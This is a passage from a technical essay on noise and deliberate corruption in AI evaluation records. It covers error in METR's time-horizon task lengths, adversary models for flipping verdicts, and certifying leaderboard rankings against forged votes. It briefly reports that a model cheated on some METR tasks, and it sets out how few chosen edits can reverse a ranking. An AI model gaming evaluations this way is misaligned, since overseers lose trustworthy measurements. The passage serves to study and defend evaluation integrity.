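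The estimate from the curve with a fixed slope moved only 6% because it had started much lower, at about 8 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 alone has too few failures on long tasks to determine a slope well, and a slope shared by all models depends less on a few uncertain lengths. After the correction, the four estimates were within about an hour of each other. This is some evidence that noise caused part of their original difference, although all four corrections assume the same noise model.

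With a shared slope, errors in the task lengths also can't change how models rank by horizon, provided all models attempt the same tasks with the same weights. This curve then ranks them by their weighted success rates, whatever the task lengths are. The errors can still change how far apart two models' horizons are.

A fifth method, which fits a smooth curve without a fixed formula, gave no 50% estimate because its curve never fell to 50% on some of the noised copies of the data. Dropping those copies and averaging the rest would bias the estimate downward, since the model looked strongest in them.

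Barry's results also show why injecting noise alone is a poor test here. Suppose a safety rule applies to any model with a 50% horizon of at least 8 hours. Opus 4.6 is above that threshold on the recorded task lengths and just below it after SIMEX. But added noise nearly always raises its horizon, so the conclusion that it is above the threshold would have a reversal rate close to zero. As with the inaccurate safety judge and the misfiled job applicants, the injected errors push the result further in the same direction as the original errors.

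As a simpler check, Barry lowered every task length above 8 hours to 8 hours. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some remained above 8 hours, so a few tasks with greatly exaggerated lengths can't explain the high estimates. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, SIMEX barely changed the 50% horizon. A correction that lowers just the latest models' horizons makes recent progress look slower, but a 36% reduction is only about two thirds of a doubling.

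The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the noise. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, and SIMEX lowered it further to 5 hours 20 minutes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates its intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, without changing the recorded task lengths. The intervals are wide enough to include Barry's estimates, but they don't correct the bias caused by noise in those lengths.

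### Errors in the pass/fail results

Scoring errors that wrongly fail a strong model on a few short tasks can also make its 50% horizon too long. When Barry altered the record so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives failures on very easy tasks an extremely low probability, so even a few of them flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

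Small error rates are enough to make the horizon meaningless at high reliability levels. Suppose 2% of verdicts flip at random and β is 1. The 50% horizon doesn't change, because at that length as many successes flip to failures as failures to successes. The 80% horizon shrinks by 8% and the 95% horizon by 39%. The recorded success rate can never exceed 98%, so no task is short enough to reach 99%.

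Kwa points out that if broken or unfair tasks limited every model to 98% success, METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for all of them. Kwa therefore wants far less than 1% label noise, and about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, before anyone tries to measure such a horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason for not reporting 99% horizons.

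Some scoring problems are systematic. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Random flips would not have shown this range, because the disputed verdicts all depend on the rule for scoring cheating.

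### Whether the errors are classical or Berkson

SIMEX assumes classical error, but some of METR's errors could be Berkson errors, where the true lengths scatter around the recorded ones. A task recorded at 16 hours is then as likely to be longer than that as shorter, even at the end of the range. Berkson error flattens the success curve but doesn't move the point where success is 50%.

Adding noise to the record can't show which kind of error it already contains. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the SIMEX results rise with added noise with either kind. If METR's errors are mostly Berkson errors, Barry's correction could be adjusting for a bias that doesn't exist.

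Zhao studies whether an AI agent becomes more likely to fail as a task goes on. If the risk of failure is the same for each minute the task would take a human, two runs of the same task will both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. On a chart of success against task length, the curve for two runs is then one doubling to the left of the curve for one. A gap of less than one doubling suggests that the risk rises during the task, provided the runs are independent and several other assumptions hold.

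Classical errors make the distance look too large, because they divide the true distance by b, the factor from the earlier example, while Berkson errors leave it unchanged. When Zhao corrected for noise using Barry's noise model and SIMEX, the median distance for leading models fell from 0.52 to 0.43 doublings, which would strengthen the evidence for a rising risk. But the same method overcorrected in a constructed example with Berkson errors. Its estimates were off by 5.5% when the errors were as large as those in single timings, and by 9.9% when they were as large as those in expert estimates.

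METR's task lengths probably contain both classical and Berkson error. An average of a few people's times has classical error. The original study set the length of seven research tasks at 8 hours each, which is closer to Berkson error if their true lengths differ. Expert estimates could have either kind, depending on how much the experts already shift them toward typical lengths.

The source of the task times also affected Zhao's conclusion. With METR's newer data, the 95% interval for the distance was entirely below one doubling for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with human timings. Zhao considers whether measurement error or differences between the two groups of tasks could explain this, but the data don't show which is right.

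*Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, a tutorial on medical data by Shaw and Shepherd (2026), stresses that corrections generally need validated or repeated measurements to show the structure of the errors. METR has some of each. For tasks with both an expert's estimate and human timings, an analyst could plot the logarithm of the timings against the logarithm of the estimates. A slope near 1 would point to Berkson error in the estimates, and a slope clearly below 1 to classical error.

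### Re-analyses from October and November 2026

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but included the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which supports the result of the 2025 test. The confidence intervals for individual horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

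This re-analysis also found that counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's correction lowered them. METR sets task lengths from successful attempts only, but if someone gives up after ten hours, the task may well take longer than that. Kwa's reason for leaving failed attempts out is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. The two adjustments are similar in size for Opus 4.6, so it is unclear whether its recorded horizon is too long or too short.

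ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded lengths of hard tasks would be too short compared with those of easy ones, and the doubling time could be wrong.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to examine how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. Experts supplied the lengths of 29% of the tasks. On 11 of 12 measures, the paper confirmed Barry's finding that a shared slope predicts results on unseen tasks better than METR's original method. Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which improved the predictions further.

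Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI models, so a small improvement can move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more progress. A few wrong verdicts could also move a horizon a long way within this range. Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR had measured the human times well, and they did not correct for errors in them.

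Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for AI, so success rates would vary a lot between them even if the human times were measured perfectly. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This variation also flattens the success curve, and SIMEX doesn't correct for it because Barry's noise model covers only errors in the human times.

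Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR responded by extending the range in an update published on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones.

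With longer tasks, the strongest models are no longer at the edge of the range, which should make their horizons less sensitive to the shape of the curve. But few people can spend weeks on a task for METR to time them, and estimates are much noisier than timings. By Barry's figures, one expert's estimate has about seven times the error variance of an average of four people's times. If the new estimates are no more accurate than the old ones, noise in the task lengths will account for more of the uncertainty in the strongest models' horizons than it did in 2025.

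## Random corruption compared with an adversary

The errors in METR's task lengths are accidental. A company that wants its model to rank first, or a contractor whose fee depends on a pass, could instead choose which entries to change. A test with random errors gives little information about whether a conclusion would still hold after such deliberate changes.

### Chosen and random flips in the worked example

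In the worked example, model A passes 840 of 1,000 items and model B passes 800. An adversary who can edit the 2,000 verdicts can cut A's lead by one with each edit, by changing one of A's passes to a fail or one of B's fails to a pass. The models are tied after 40 such edits, and B is ahead after 41, which is 2.05% of the verdicts.

If the items are true/false questions and the opponent can edit the answer key, 21 changes are enough to put B ahead of A. A is right and B is wrong on 90 of the questions. Changing the key on one of these takes a point from A and gives one to B, so the scores are tied after 20 changes.

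When each verdict flips independently with a probability of 2%, about 40 verdicts still change, but B overtakes A in only about one copy in a billion. This figure comes from the binomial distribution, because the normal approximation in the earlier table is inaccurate for such rare events. A flip reduces A's lead if it changes one of A's passes or one of B's fails, which make up 1,040 of the 2,000 verdicts. Flipping any of the other 960 increases the lead. Of 40 random flips, about 21 reduce the lead and 19 increase it, so it shrinks by less than two passes on average.

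An adversary's flips all push the same way, so 40 of them move the lead by 40. Random flips mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of their total effect grows only with the square root of their number and is about 6 for 40 flips. Random flips must change about 330 verdicts to put B ahead in 5% of copies, eight times as many as the adversary needs.

Collecting more data helps much more against random errors than against an adversary. In the next table, the scores stay at 84% and 80% while the number of items varies.

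| Items | Chosen flips that put B ahead | Share of all verdicts | Copies with B ahead when 20% flip at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.5% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 41 | 2.05% | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 401 | 2.005% | 0.001% |

A larger record protects against an opponent who can make only a fixed number of edits, such as someone with access for one afternoon, but it gives almost no protection against one who can alter a fixed share of the entries.

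### Corruption models in order of strength

Statisticians define corruption models by what an adversary may choose and when. With *independent flips* at a fixed rate ρ (symmetric noise), the adversary chooses nothing, and A stays ahead on average as long as ρ is below 50%.

In *Huber contamination*, named after the statistician Peter Huber, the opponent picks a distribution E of false entries. Each recorded entry then comes from the mixture

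(1 − ε)D + εE,

where D is the true distribution and ε is the share of false entries. The opponent decides what the false entries look like but not which true ones they replace. Independent flips at a rate ρ are a special case, in which coin tosses replace a share 2ρ of the entries. An opponent who wants B to win would do better to replace A's verdicts with fails and B's with passes. A's expected score is then 840(1 − ε) and B's is 800 + 200ε. They are equal when ε is 3.8%, or about 77 replaced verdicts.

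An *oblivious adversary* must choose the corruption before seeing the sample, but definitions differ on what else it may do. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), the adversary chooses in advance which entries to overwrite and what to write there. In the example, this adversary doesn't know which verdicts will be passes. Its best plan is to overwrite only A's verdicts with fails, because 84% of them are passes and overwriting a pass lowers A's score. Overwriting 48 verdicts puts B ahead about half the time, and overwriting 54 does so about 97% of the time.

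In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) let the oblivious adversary alter the distribution itself, so the rule for changing an entry can depend on its true value. The rule "turn 4.8% of A's passes into fails" changes 40 verdicts on average and makes the expected scores equal. A judge that wrongly failed 4.8% of A's correct answers, and made no other mistakes, would have the same effect without anyone intending it. This version of the oblivious adversary therefore also covers class-conditional noise, including noise whose rate differs between competitors.

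An *adaptive adversary* sees the whole sample and then changes up to a fraction ε of the entries. Statisticians call this *strong contamination*, and learning theorists call it *nasty noise*.

| Corruption model | What the opponent chooses | Changed or overwritten verdicts that level the scores on average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent flips | Nothing | No rate below 50% is enough |
| Huber contamination | The distribution of false entries | 77 |
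| Oblivious, overwriting entries | Which entries to overwrite, and with what, before the draw | 48 |
| Oblivious, altering the distribution | A rule that depends on each entry's true value | 40 |
| Adaptive | Which entries to change, after seeing them all | 40 |

The number of edits falls by far the most between independent flips and Huber contamination, where the opponent can first choose a direction. Letting the opponent see the verdicts reduces the number further, but only from 77 to 40.

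In the *malicious noise* model, each entry has the same independent chance of being open to alteration, and the opponent chooses what to write in those that are. The owner of the audited system in Ajarra and Basu's fairness experiment could alter entries in this way. In the worked example, the scores are equal on average when the opponent can alter 3.8% of the verdicts, the same percentage as under Huber contamination.

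Research on learning from noisy examples shows the same gap between random and chosen errors. As Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, many learning algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under independent label flips at any rate below 50%, given enough data. Against an adversary, the noise rate η limits accuracy however much data the algorithm has. For algorithms that don't randomize their predictions, the lowest error rate they can guarantee is generally η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. With η at 10%, these limits are about 11% and 20%.

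### What an opponent gains by seeing the data

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* that adaptive and oblivious adversaries are nearly equivalent in power against algorithms that use the data only through averages. Accuracy scores, pass rates and selection rates are all averages, which is why seeing the verdicts helped the adversary so little in the worked example.

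They also give an example where seeing the data matters a great deal. A fair coin is tossed many times, and the result passes only if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can make heads somewhat more or less likely, but the result will still pass about 1% of the time. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and reach the nearest multiple by changing at most 50 tosses, which is a tiny share of a long series.

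Blanc and Valiant then proved a general equivalence, with the condition that the algorithm may need more data. Take any algorithm that works on n entries against an oblivious adversary. To protect it from the adaptive version of that adversary, collect a larger sample of m entries, let the adversary corrupt it, draw n of the entries at random and run the original algorithm on those. For any test of the output, the highest success rate that the adaptive adversary can achieve is then within δ of the highest that the oblivious one can, provided m is of the order of

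n⁴(ln k)²/δ⁴,

where k is the number of values that an entry could have after corruption, including its original value. For pass/fail verdicts, k is 2.

Subsampling works because the opponent doesn't know which entries the algorithm will use. In the coin example, changing 50 tosses in a very long series has little effect on the number of heads in a short random subsample, so the opponent can no longer control whether that number is a multiple of 100.

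The proof has to account for adaptive corruptions that no single oblivious corruption can reproduce. Suppose an adaptive adversary may change half of a series of fair coin tosses. If most are heads, it turns the rest into heads. Otherwise, it turns them all into tails. Every subsample then contains only heads or only tails. An oblivious adversary could reproduce this pattern by choosing at random between "all heads" and "all tails" before the draw. Blanc and Valiant showed that a random choice among oblivious corruptions can always imitate the effect that an adaptive corruption still has after subsampling. At least one of those oblivious corruptions must do as much harm as their average, so an adaptive adversary can gain almost nothing over an oblivious one.

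For n = 1,000, two possible values and a δ of 5%, the formula for the guarantee gives nearly 10¹⁷ entries, before multiplying by an unstated constant. This is an upper limit, and far fewer may be enough, but Blanc and Valiant also proved that some tasks need many more entries against an adaptive adversary. One such task is estimating how many different values occur in a population, when all that occur are equally common and the adversary can delete entries. With a million possible values, this takes roughly 1,000 entries against an oblivious adversary and roughly a million against an adaptive one, ignoring logarithmic factors.

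Evaluators can apply the underlying idea without the formula by making a random choice the opponent cannot predict. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) analyzes an opponent who can replace up to b of the M verdicts in a pool before someone draws a random panel from it. This changes the pool's share of positive verdicts by at most b/M. If 20 of 1,000 verdicts in the pool are false, a panel of 25 will contain 0.5 false verdicts on average. An opponent who waits until after the draw needs to replace at most 13 verdicts to control the panel's majority. The paper's analysis doesn't cover that opponent, so the organizer has to keep the panel secret, or at least prevent changes after the draw.

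#### A test where seeing the data matters

Canonne and colleagues found a standard statistical problem in which the adaptive adversary is clearly stronger. Each data point is a list of d numbers with normally distributed noise. The tester must decide whether the true mean of the points is zero or lies at least a distance α from zero. The usual test averages the points and measures the length of the result, which takes about √d/α² points when the data are clean. If an opponent corrupts a share ε, the numbers needed are approximately:

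- adaptive adversary: max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴)
- oblivious adversary: max(√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²))

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and they apply when ε is well below α. If d is very large compared with 1/α and 1/ε, the formulas reduce to dε²/α⁴ and dε³/α⁴. With 1% corruption, the test then needs about 100 times as much data against the adaptive adversary.

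The difference between adaptive and oblivious adversaries comes from chance patterns in the clean points. Even when the true mean is zero, the sum of these points has some random direction. An adaptive adversary can see this direction and line up the false points with it, which makes the total much longer. An oblivious adversary has to guess, and in d dimensions the correlation between a guess and the sum's direction is typically only about 1/√d, or 1% for 10,000 dimensions.

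This advantage disappears when d = 1, as in a comparison of two scores, because both formulas reduce to 1/α². A conclusion that combines small differences across thousands of categories could be more vulnerable to an adaptive adversary. Canonne and colleagues also note that estimating the mean, rather than testing whether it is zero, takes about the same amount of data against either adversary. The oblivious formula for testing depends on a very slow algorithm, and they found strong evidence that no fast algorithm can match it.

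#### How the results fit together

The equivalence and the separation are compatible because Blanc and Valiant count two adversaries as equivalent if a polynomial increase in sample size offsets the difference between them. For some settings of the mean-testing problem, n points are enough against an oblivious adversary, while an adaptive one requires about n^(4/3). If 1,000 points are enough against the oblivious adversary, for example, the adaptive one could require about 10,000. That is a large difference to anyone paying for the data, but well within what the equivalence theorem permits.

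*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a learning problem that an algorithm can solve when an oblivious adversary adds false points, but that no algorithm can solve, with any amount of data, when an adaptive adversary adds them. This does not contradict Blanc and Valiant's theorem. The sample size in the theorem grows with the number of possible values for each entry, and this problem allows infinitely many, so the theorem gives no finite guarantee for it. Verdicts, votes and group labels have only a few possible values, so the construction does not apply to most evaluation records.

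Seeing the data gives an adversary almost no advantage when the task is to choose between two fully specified distributions. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) proved that an adaptive adversary with budget ε is about as hard to resist as an oblivious one with a slightly larger budget. They also found that Huber contamination at 2ε is at least as hard to resist, up to a constant factor, as an oblivious adversary who can alter a share ε of the distribution. The ratio in the worked example is also close to two, at 77 verdicts to 40.

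Their paper also shows that, for some pairs of distributions, a test designed for slightly too little corruption fails completely, and collecting more data makes it worse. An evaluator who is unsure how many entries an opponent could alter should therefore plan for the highest plausible number.

These theorems compare adversaries who all choose harmful errors but differ in how much they know when choosing. They don't show that independent flips are equivalent to an adversary. Independent flips are one of the corruptions available to an oblivious adversary with a large enough budget, so a conclusion that holds against everything such an adversary can do will usually hold under independent flips too. But holding under independent flips is no evidence that it would hold against the adversary. Subsampling doesn't change this, because if an adversary has put B ahead with 41 chosen flips, B is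 also ahead on average in a random half of the items.

### Searching for harmful patterns

Real errors can follow a harmful pattern even when nobody intends it. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe SAVAGE, a program that searches for the most harmful pattern of this kind. They corrupted training data, retrained the models and measured performance on test data. Their figures therefore don't apply to evaluation records, but the search method can be used on them.

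The user chooses a type of error, such as missing values, wrong labels or missing rows, and limits how much of the data it may affect. SAVAGE then searches for a group of rows to corrupt. It starts with groups defined by one column, such as age, keeps those where corruption does the most harm, and adds more columns to their definitions. For each definition, it adjusts the cutoffs and the error probability. Every trial runs the whole pipeline, including any automatic data cleaning, so the search works without information about the pipeline's internals.

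The clearest comparison between random errors and an adversary used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The pipeline cleaned the data with a tool called BoostClean and then trained a logistic regression or a neural network. The table shows the resulting AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For random errors, it shows the worst AUC from 100 draws.

| Limit on missing values | Logistic regression, random | Logistic regression, SAVAGE | Neural network, random | Neural network, SAVAGE |
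|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

According to the paper's abstract, around 5% corruption is enough to cause severe damage, although this comparison starts at 10%. Missing values did less harm than wrong labels or missing rows. When either of those affected 15% of the census data, the AUC fell below 0.6 for every cleaning method that Zhu and colleagues tried.

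SAVAGE also found more damaging patterns of missing values than people had designed. On a set of 905 diabetes records, a model had an F1 score of 0.95 with clean data. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. With a 10% limit, an earlier benchmark's handmade patterns lowered the score to 0.88, and SAVAGE's pattern lowered it to 0.81. With a 30% limit, the scores were 0.87 and 0.36. SAVAGE deleted values for people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. The handmade patterns did not depend on whether the person had diabetes, which was the outcome the model was meant to predict.

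Methods designed to cope with bad data did not always help. Zhu and colleagues tested Fair Sampler, a method for training fair models despite wrong labels, on the census data with at most 10% of the labels wrong. Fair Sampler kept the gap in true-positive rates between groups small, at 0.06, but its F1 score was only 0.20. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.32 on the same corrupted data and 0.555 on clean data.

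There is good evidence that real gaps in data follow patterns. Zhu and colleagues used the other columns in 398 public census tables to predict which values were missing from each incomplete column, and achieved an F1 score above 0.9 for 91% of the incomplete columns. Some of these gaps are probably intentional, such as those left by questions that don't apply to everyone, but deleting values completely at random would poorly imitate both intentional and unintentional gaps.

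Still, most patterns are much less harmful than the worst one. In one experiment on employee records, the researchers tried all 5,619 combinations of columns that could determine which values go missing, and tuned each to do as much damage as possible. Of these, 87% lowered the AUC by less than 0.08, and only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more. A search like SAVAGE's therefore shows how much damage an unlucky pattern could do without showing how much accidental patterns usually do.

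An analyst can run a similar search on an evaluation record by corrupting one subject, source or answer style at a time. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 true/false questions are about chemistry, and A's whole lead comes from them. A alone is right on 45 of the chemistry questions and B alone on 5, while on the other 900 questions each alone is right on 45. If a random half of the chemistry answers in the key are wrong, 5% of the whole key is wrong, and B overtakes A in about 44% of the corrupted copies. If the same number of errors is spread over all the questions, B almost never overtakes A.

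### Which model to use

Independent flips are a suitable model for errors with no common cause, such as typing slips, misclicks and raters who answer without reading. If a record contains only such errors, testing it against an adaptive adversary would be too strict, since nearly every close result would fail.

If errors share a cause, such as a faulty template or a judge that scores long answers too low, the matching worst case is the oblivious adversary, because the cause existed before anyone collected the data and doesn't depend on the result. When the recheck has identified the pattern of errors, simulating that pattern is more informative than searching for the worst one.

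The adaptive adversary fits a party that has a stake in the result and can edit the record after seeing it, such as a developer who runs the evaluation, stores the verdicts and reports the score. The relevant measure is then the smallest number of chosen changes that would reverse the conclusion. The section on certification covers guarantees against such changes. The adversary model should also match the party's access to the data. Ordinary voters on a leaderboard can add votes but cannot delete other people's, and a contractor who writes an answer key before any AI model has taken the test is closer to an oblivious adversary.

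A random recheck can help distinguish random errors from an adversary's changes. If an opponent has made the 41 chosen flips and an auditor rechecks 100 of the 2,000 verdicts, the auditor has about a 12% chance of missing every flip. With 300 rechecked verdicts, that chance falls to about 0.1%, and the auditor finds six flips on average. All six will have hurt A, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the six were independent flips. A judge biased against A would also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove intent, but in either case independent flips are the wrong model for that record.

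## Certifying that a conclusion is robust

A certificate must specify the conclusion, the record, the corruption model, the amount of corruption and the confidence. In the worked example, model A passes 840 of 1,000 items and model B passes 800. One valid certificate is "if each of the 2,000 verdicts flips independently with a probability of 10%, B overtakes A in at most 1.5% of noisy copies, with 95% confidence". The claim "A's lead is robust to 10% noise" is too vague to be true or false because it leaves out the corruption model. A usually stays ahead when verdicts flip independently at that rate, but an adversary can put B ahead by changing about 2% of them.

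### Bounds from simulation

If an analyst makes N corrupted copies of the data and finds no reversals, reversals are still possible, but the 95% upper limit on their rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N. If the true reversal rate were u, all N copies would keep the conclusion with probability (1 − u)^N, which is 5% when u equals that limit. The 1,000 copies in *XL-SafetyBench* contained no reversals, so the 95% upper limit is about 0.3% at the error rates assumed there.

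With x reversals, the exact upper limit, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of u that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(N, i) uⁱ(1 − u)^(N − i) = 0.05,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of N. A spreadsheet gives it as BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, N − x). For 1,000 copies, the limits are:

| Reversals in 1,000 copies | 95% upper limit on the reversal rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
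| 2 | 0.63% |
| 5 | 1.05% |
| 8 | 1.44% |

At 10% noise, the worked example would produce about 8 reversals in 1,000 copies.

Raw rates can be very misleading when events are rare. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) gives an example from audits of differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals little about any one training record. If an attack correctly identifies one record and makes no false identifications, the raw rates suggest that the model has no privacy, but two more trials could remove all the evidence for that conclusion. Auditors therefore use Clopper–Pearson confidence limits on the rates instead of the raw rates.

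The analyst has to fix N in advance. Someone who keeps adding copies until the limit looks low enough will report a limit that is too low more than 5% of the time. Certifying ten conclusions at once means dividing the 5% chance of error among them, and allowing each 0.5% raises the limit for zero reversals from 3/N to 5.3/N. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides its allowance for error in this way when bounding how often a filter misses altered versions of what it should catch. Its guarantee covers only the alterations its own generator produces, just as a simulation covers only the form of noise the analyst injected.

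The noise rate is usually an estimate too. The earlier recheck of 300 entries gave a 95% interval from 2.3% to 6.9%. The upper end of such an interval is too low about 2.5% of the time. The analyst can run the simulation at 6.9% and use the remaining 2.5% of a 5% error allowance for the limit on the reversal rate, which is then 0.37% if 1,000 copies contain no reversals. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which presents a method for certifying models with imperfect AI judges, measures a similar effect. Its "Oracle Gap" is the performance a test loses because the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates.

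### Bounds from a formula

For independent flips, an inequality can limit the reversal rate without any simulation. At a noise rate of 10%, A's expected lead is 32 items, so B draws level only if the lead falls at least 32 below its average. Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of this at no more than

exp(−2 × 32²/2,000) = 0.36.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance and gives

exp(−32²/(2 × (180 + 0.9 × 32/3))) = 0.07,

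where 180 is the total variance of the 2,000 verdicts and 0.9 is the furthest that one verdict can be from its expected value. The true probability is about 0.009, or 0.008 without ties.

Hoeffding's inequality is so loose because it assumes only that each verdict lies between 0 and 1. It therefore allows for a variance of 0.25 per verdict, that of a fair coin toss, while flips at 10% have a variance of 0.09. Bernstein's inequality corrects for this but still overstates the tail. At z standard deviations from the average, bounds of this type are close to exp(−z²/2), and the true tail is smaller by a factor of roughly z√(2π). Here z is 2.4, so the factor is about 6. Maity's bound on the volatility of fairness scores is also valid but loose. No individual's score violated it, and the observed volatility was far below it on all three datasets.

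A loose bound is still useful when reversals are too rare to simulate. With 10,000 items and the same percentages, Bernstein's inequality shows that the reversal rate at 10% noise is at most about one in 500 billion. A simulation would need more than a trillion copies of the data to show the same thing.

Bernstein's inequality also works when the exact error rates are unknown. Suppose each verdict has its own flip rate, the flips are independent, and no rate exceeds some maximum. In the worst case for A, the 1,040 verdicts whose flips would hurt A each flip with the maximum probability, and the other 960 never flip. If the maximum is 1%, the probability that B catches up with A is at most one in three billion. At 2% the bound is 0.1%, and at 3% it is 31%. Above 3.8%, A's expected lead in the worst case is negative, so there is no guarantee. Unlike a simulation of symmetric noise, this certificate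 covers a judge that is biased against A.

### Counting the changes a score can absorb

When a score is a sum of verdicts, an evaluator can calculate exactly how many changed verdicts a conclusion can withstand. "B does not beat A" holds after any 40 changes, and "A's score is higher than B's" holds after any 39. These certificates apply whichever verdicts change, so they need no confidence level.

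They also cover errors that are already in the record, which the simulation and the inequalities do not. If at most 39 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong, the correct record differs from this one in at most 39 verdicts, so A's true score must be higher. This condition is strict, because a noise rate of 2.3% would make about 46 verdicts wrong, which is over the limit.

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives a general rule for comparing two models. Let Δ be the number of items that A wins minus the number that B wins. A's lead survives up to Δ − 1 forged items (ones added to the record) or up to ⌈Δ/2⌉ − 1 altered ones, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the true/false version of the worked example, A alone is right on 90 questions and B alone on 50, so Δ is 40 and the lead survives 39 forged questions or 19 altered ones. An altered question can change Δ by 2, twice as much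 as a forged one, because it can turn a win for B into a win for A.

### Certificates that also allow for sampling error

This kind of count applies only to the items in the record. Khosravi and Huo also certify claims about the process that produced those items, in the form "A is better than B, unless more than a stated number of records are corrupt". Their method treats the evidence for A as the winnings of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on A at every item.

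With a bet of 0.4, each win for A multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2, each loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If A has no advantage and the records are genuine, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In the true/false example it reaches 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁵⁰, or about 191. A forged win can multiply the wealth by at most 1.2, and dividing 191 by 1.2 twelve times still leaves more than 20. The claim that A is better therefore survives 12 forged questions. Turning a loss into a win replaces a factor of 0.8 with 1.2, which multiplies the wealth by 1.5, so the claim survives 5 altered questions.

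These numbers are much lower than 39 and 19 because the claim now concerns other questions of the same kind, which A and B have not answered. This claim assumes that the 1,000 questions are an independent sample. The analyst also has to choose the bet without looking at the results. Khosravi and Huo avoid relying on one choice by running 14 bets of different sizes and averaging them.

The certificate is valid at every moment, so an attacker gains nothing by watching a leaderboard and waiting for a close contest. Khosravi and Huo tested this by replaying real votes from Chatbot Arena with a burst of forged votes added for a slightly worse model. They recomputed ordinary confidence intervals as votes arrived. These intervals put the worse model ahead in 40% of replays with 100 forged votes and in practically all replays with 400. The new certificate did so about 1% of the time.

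They then applied the method to 1.8 million votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. These are three of their results:

| Claim | Votes on the pair | Forged votes that the finished record survives | Forged votes certified | Altered votes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B is better than Llama-3-8B | 14,858 | 2,286 | 2,056 | 1,009 |
| Claude 3 Opus is better than GPT-4-0125-preview | 7,190 | 221 | 11 | 5 |
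| GPT-4-Turbo is better than Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 68 | None | None |

Allowing for sampling error reduces the margin by about 10% when the lead is large and by nearly 100% when the lead is small. Making many claims at once reduces it further. Khosravi and Huo certified GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 53 forged votes as a single claim, but could not certify it when they covered all 16,512 ordered pairs of models together. On SWE-bench Verified, no lead among the six best models, which scored between 72.8% and 76.8%, could be certified even as a single claim.

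The certificate is expressed as a number of corrupt records, so readers also need to know how easily one person can produce them. A single attacker with many accounts may be able to cast a few hundred votes. The method doesn't cover attackers who suppress genuine votes.

### Why fitted rankings are harder to certify

Each verdict counts equally toward a score whatever happens to the others, but removing one vote from a Bradley-Terry ranking shifts all the estimated strengths and changes how much each remaining vote matters. There are too many combinations of votes to check them all, and votes that seem to have little effect individually can have a large effect when removed together, a problem known as *masking*.

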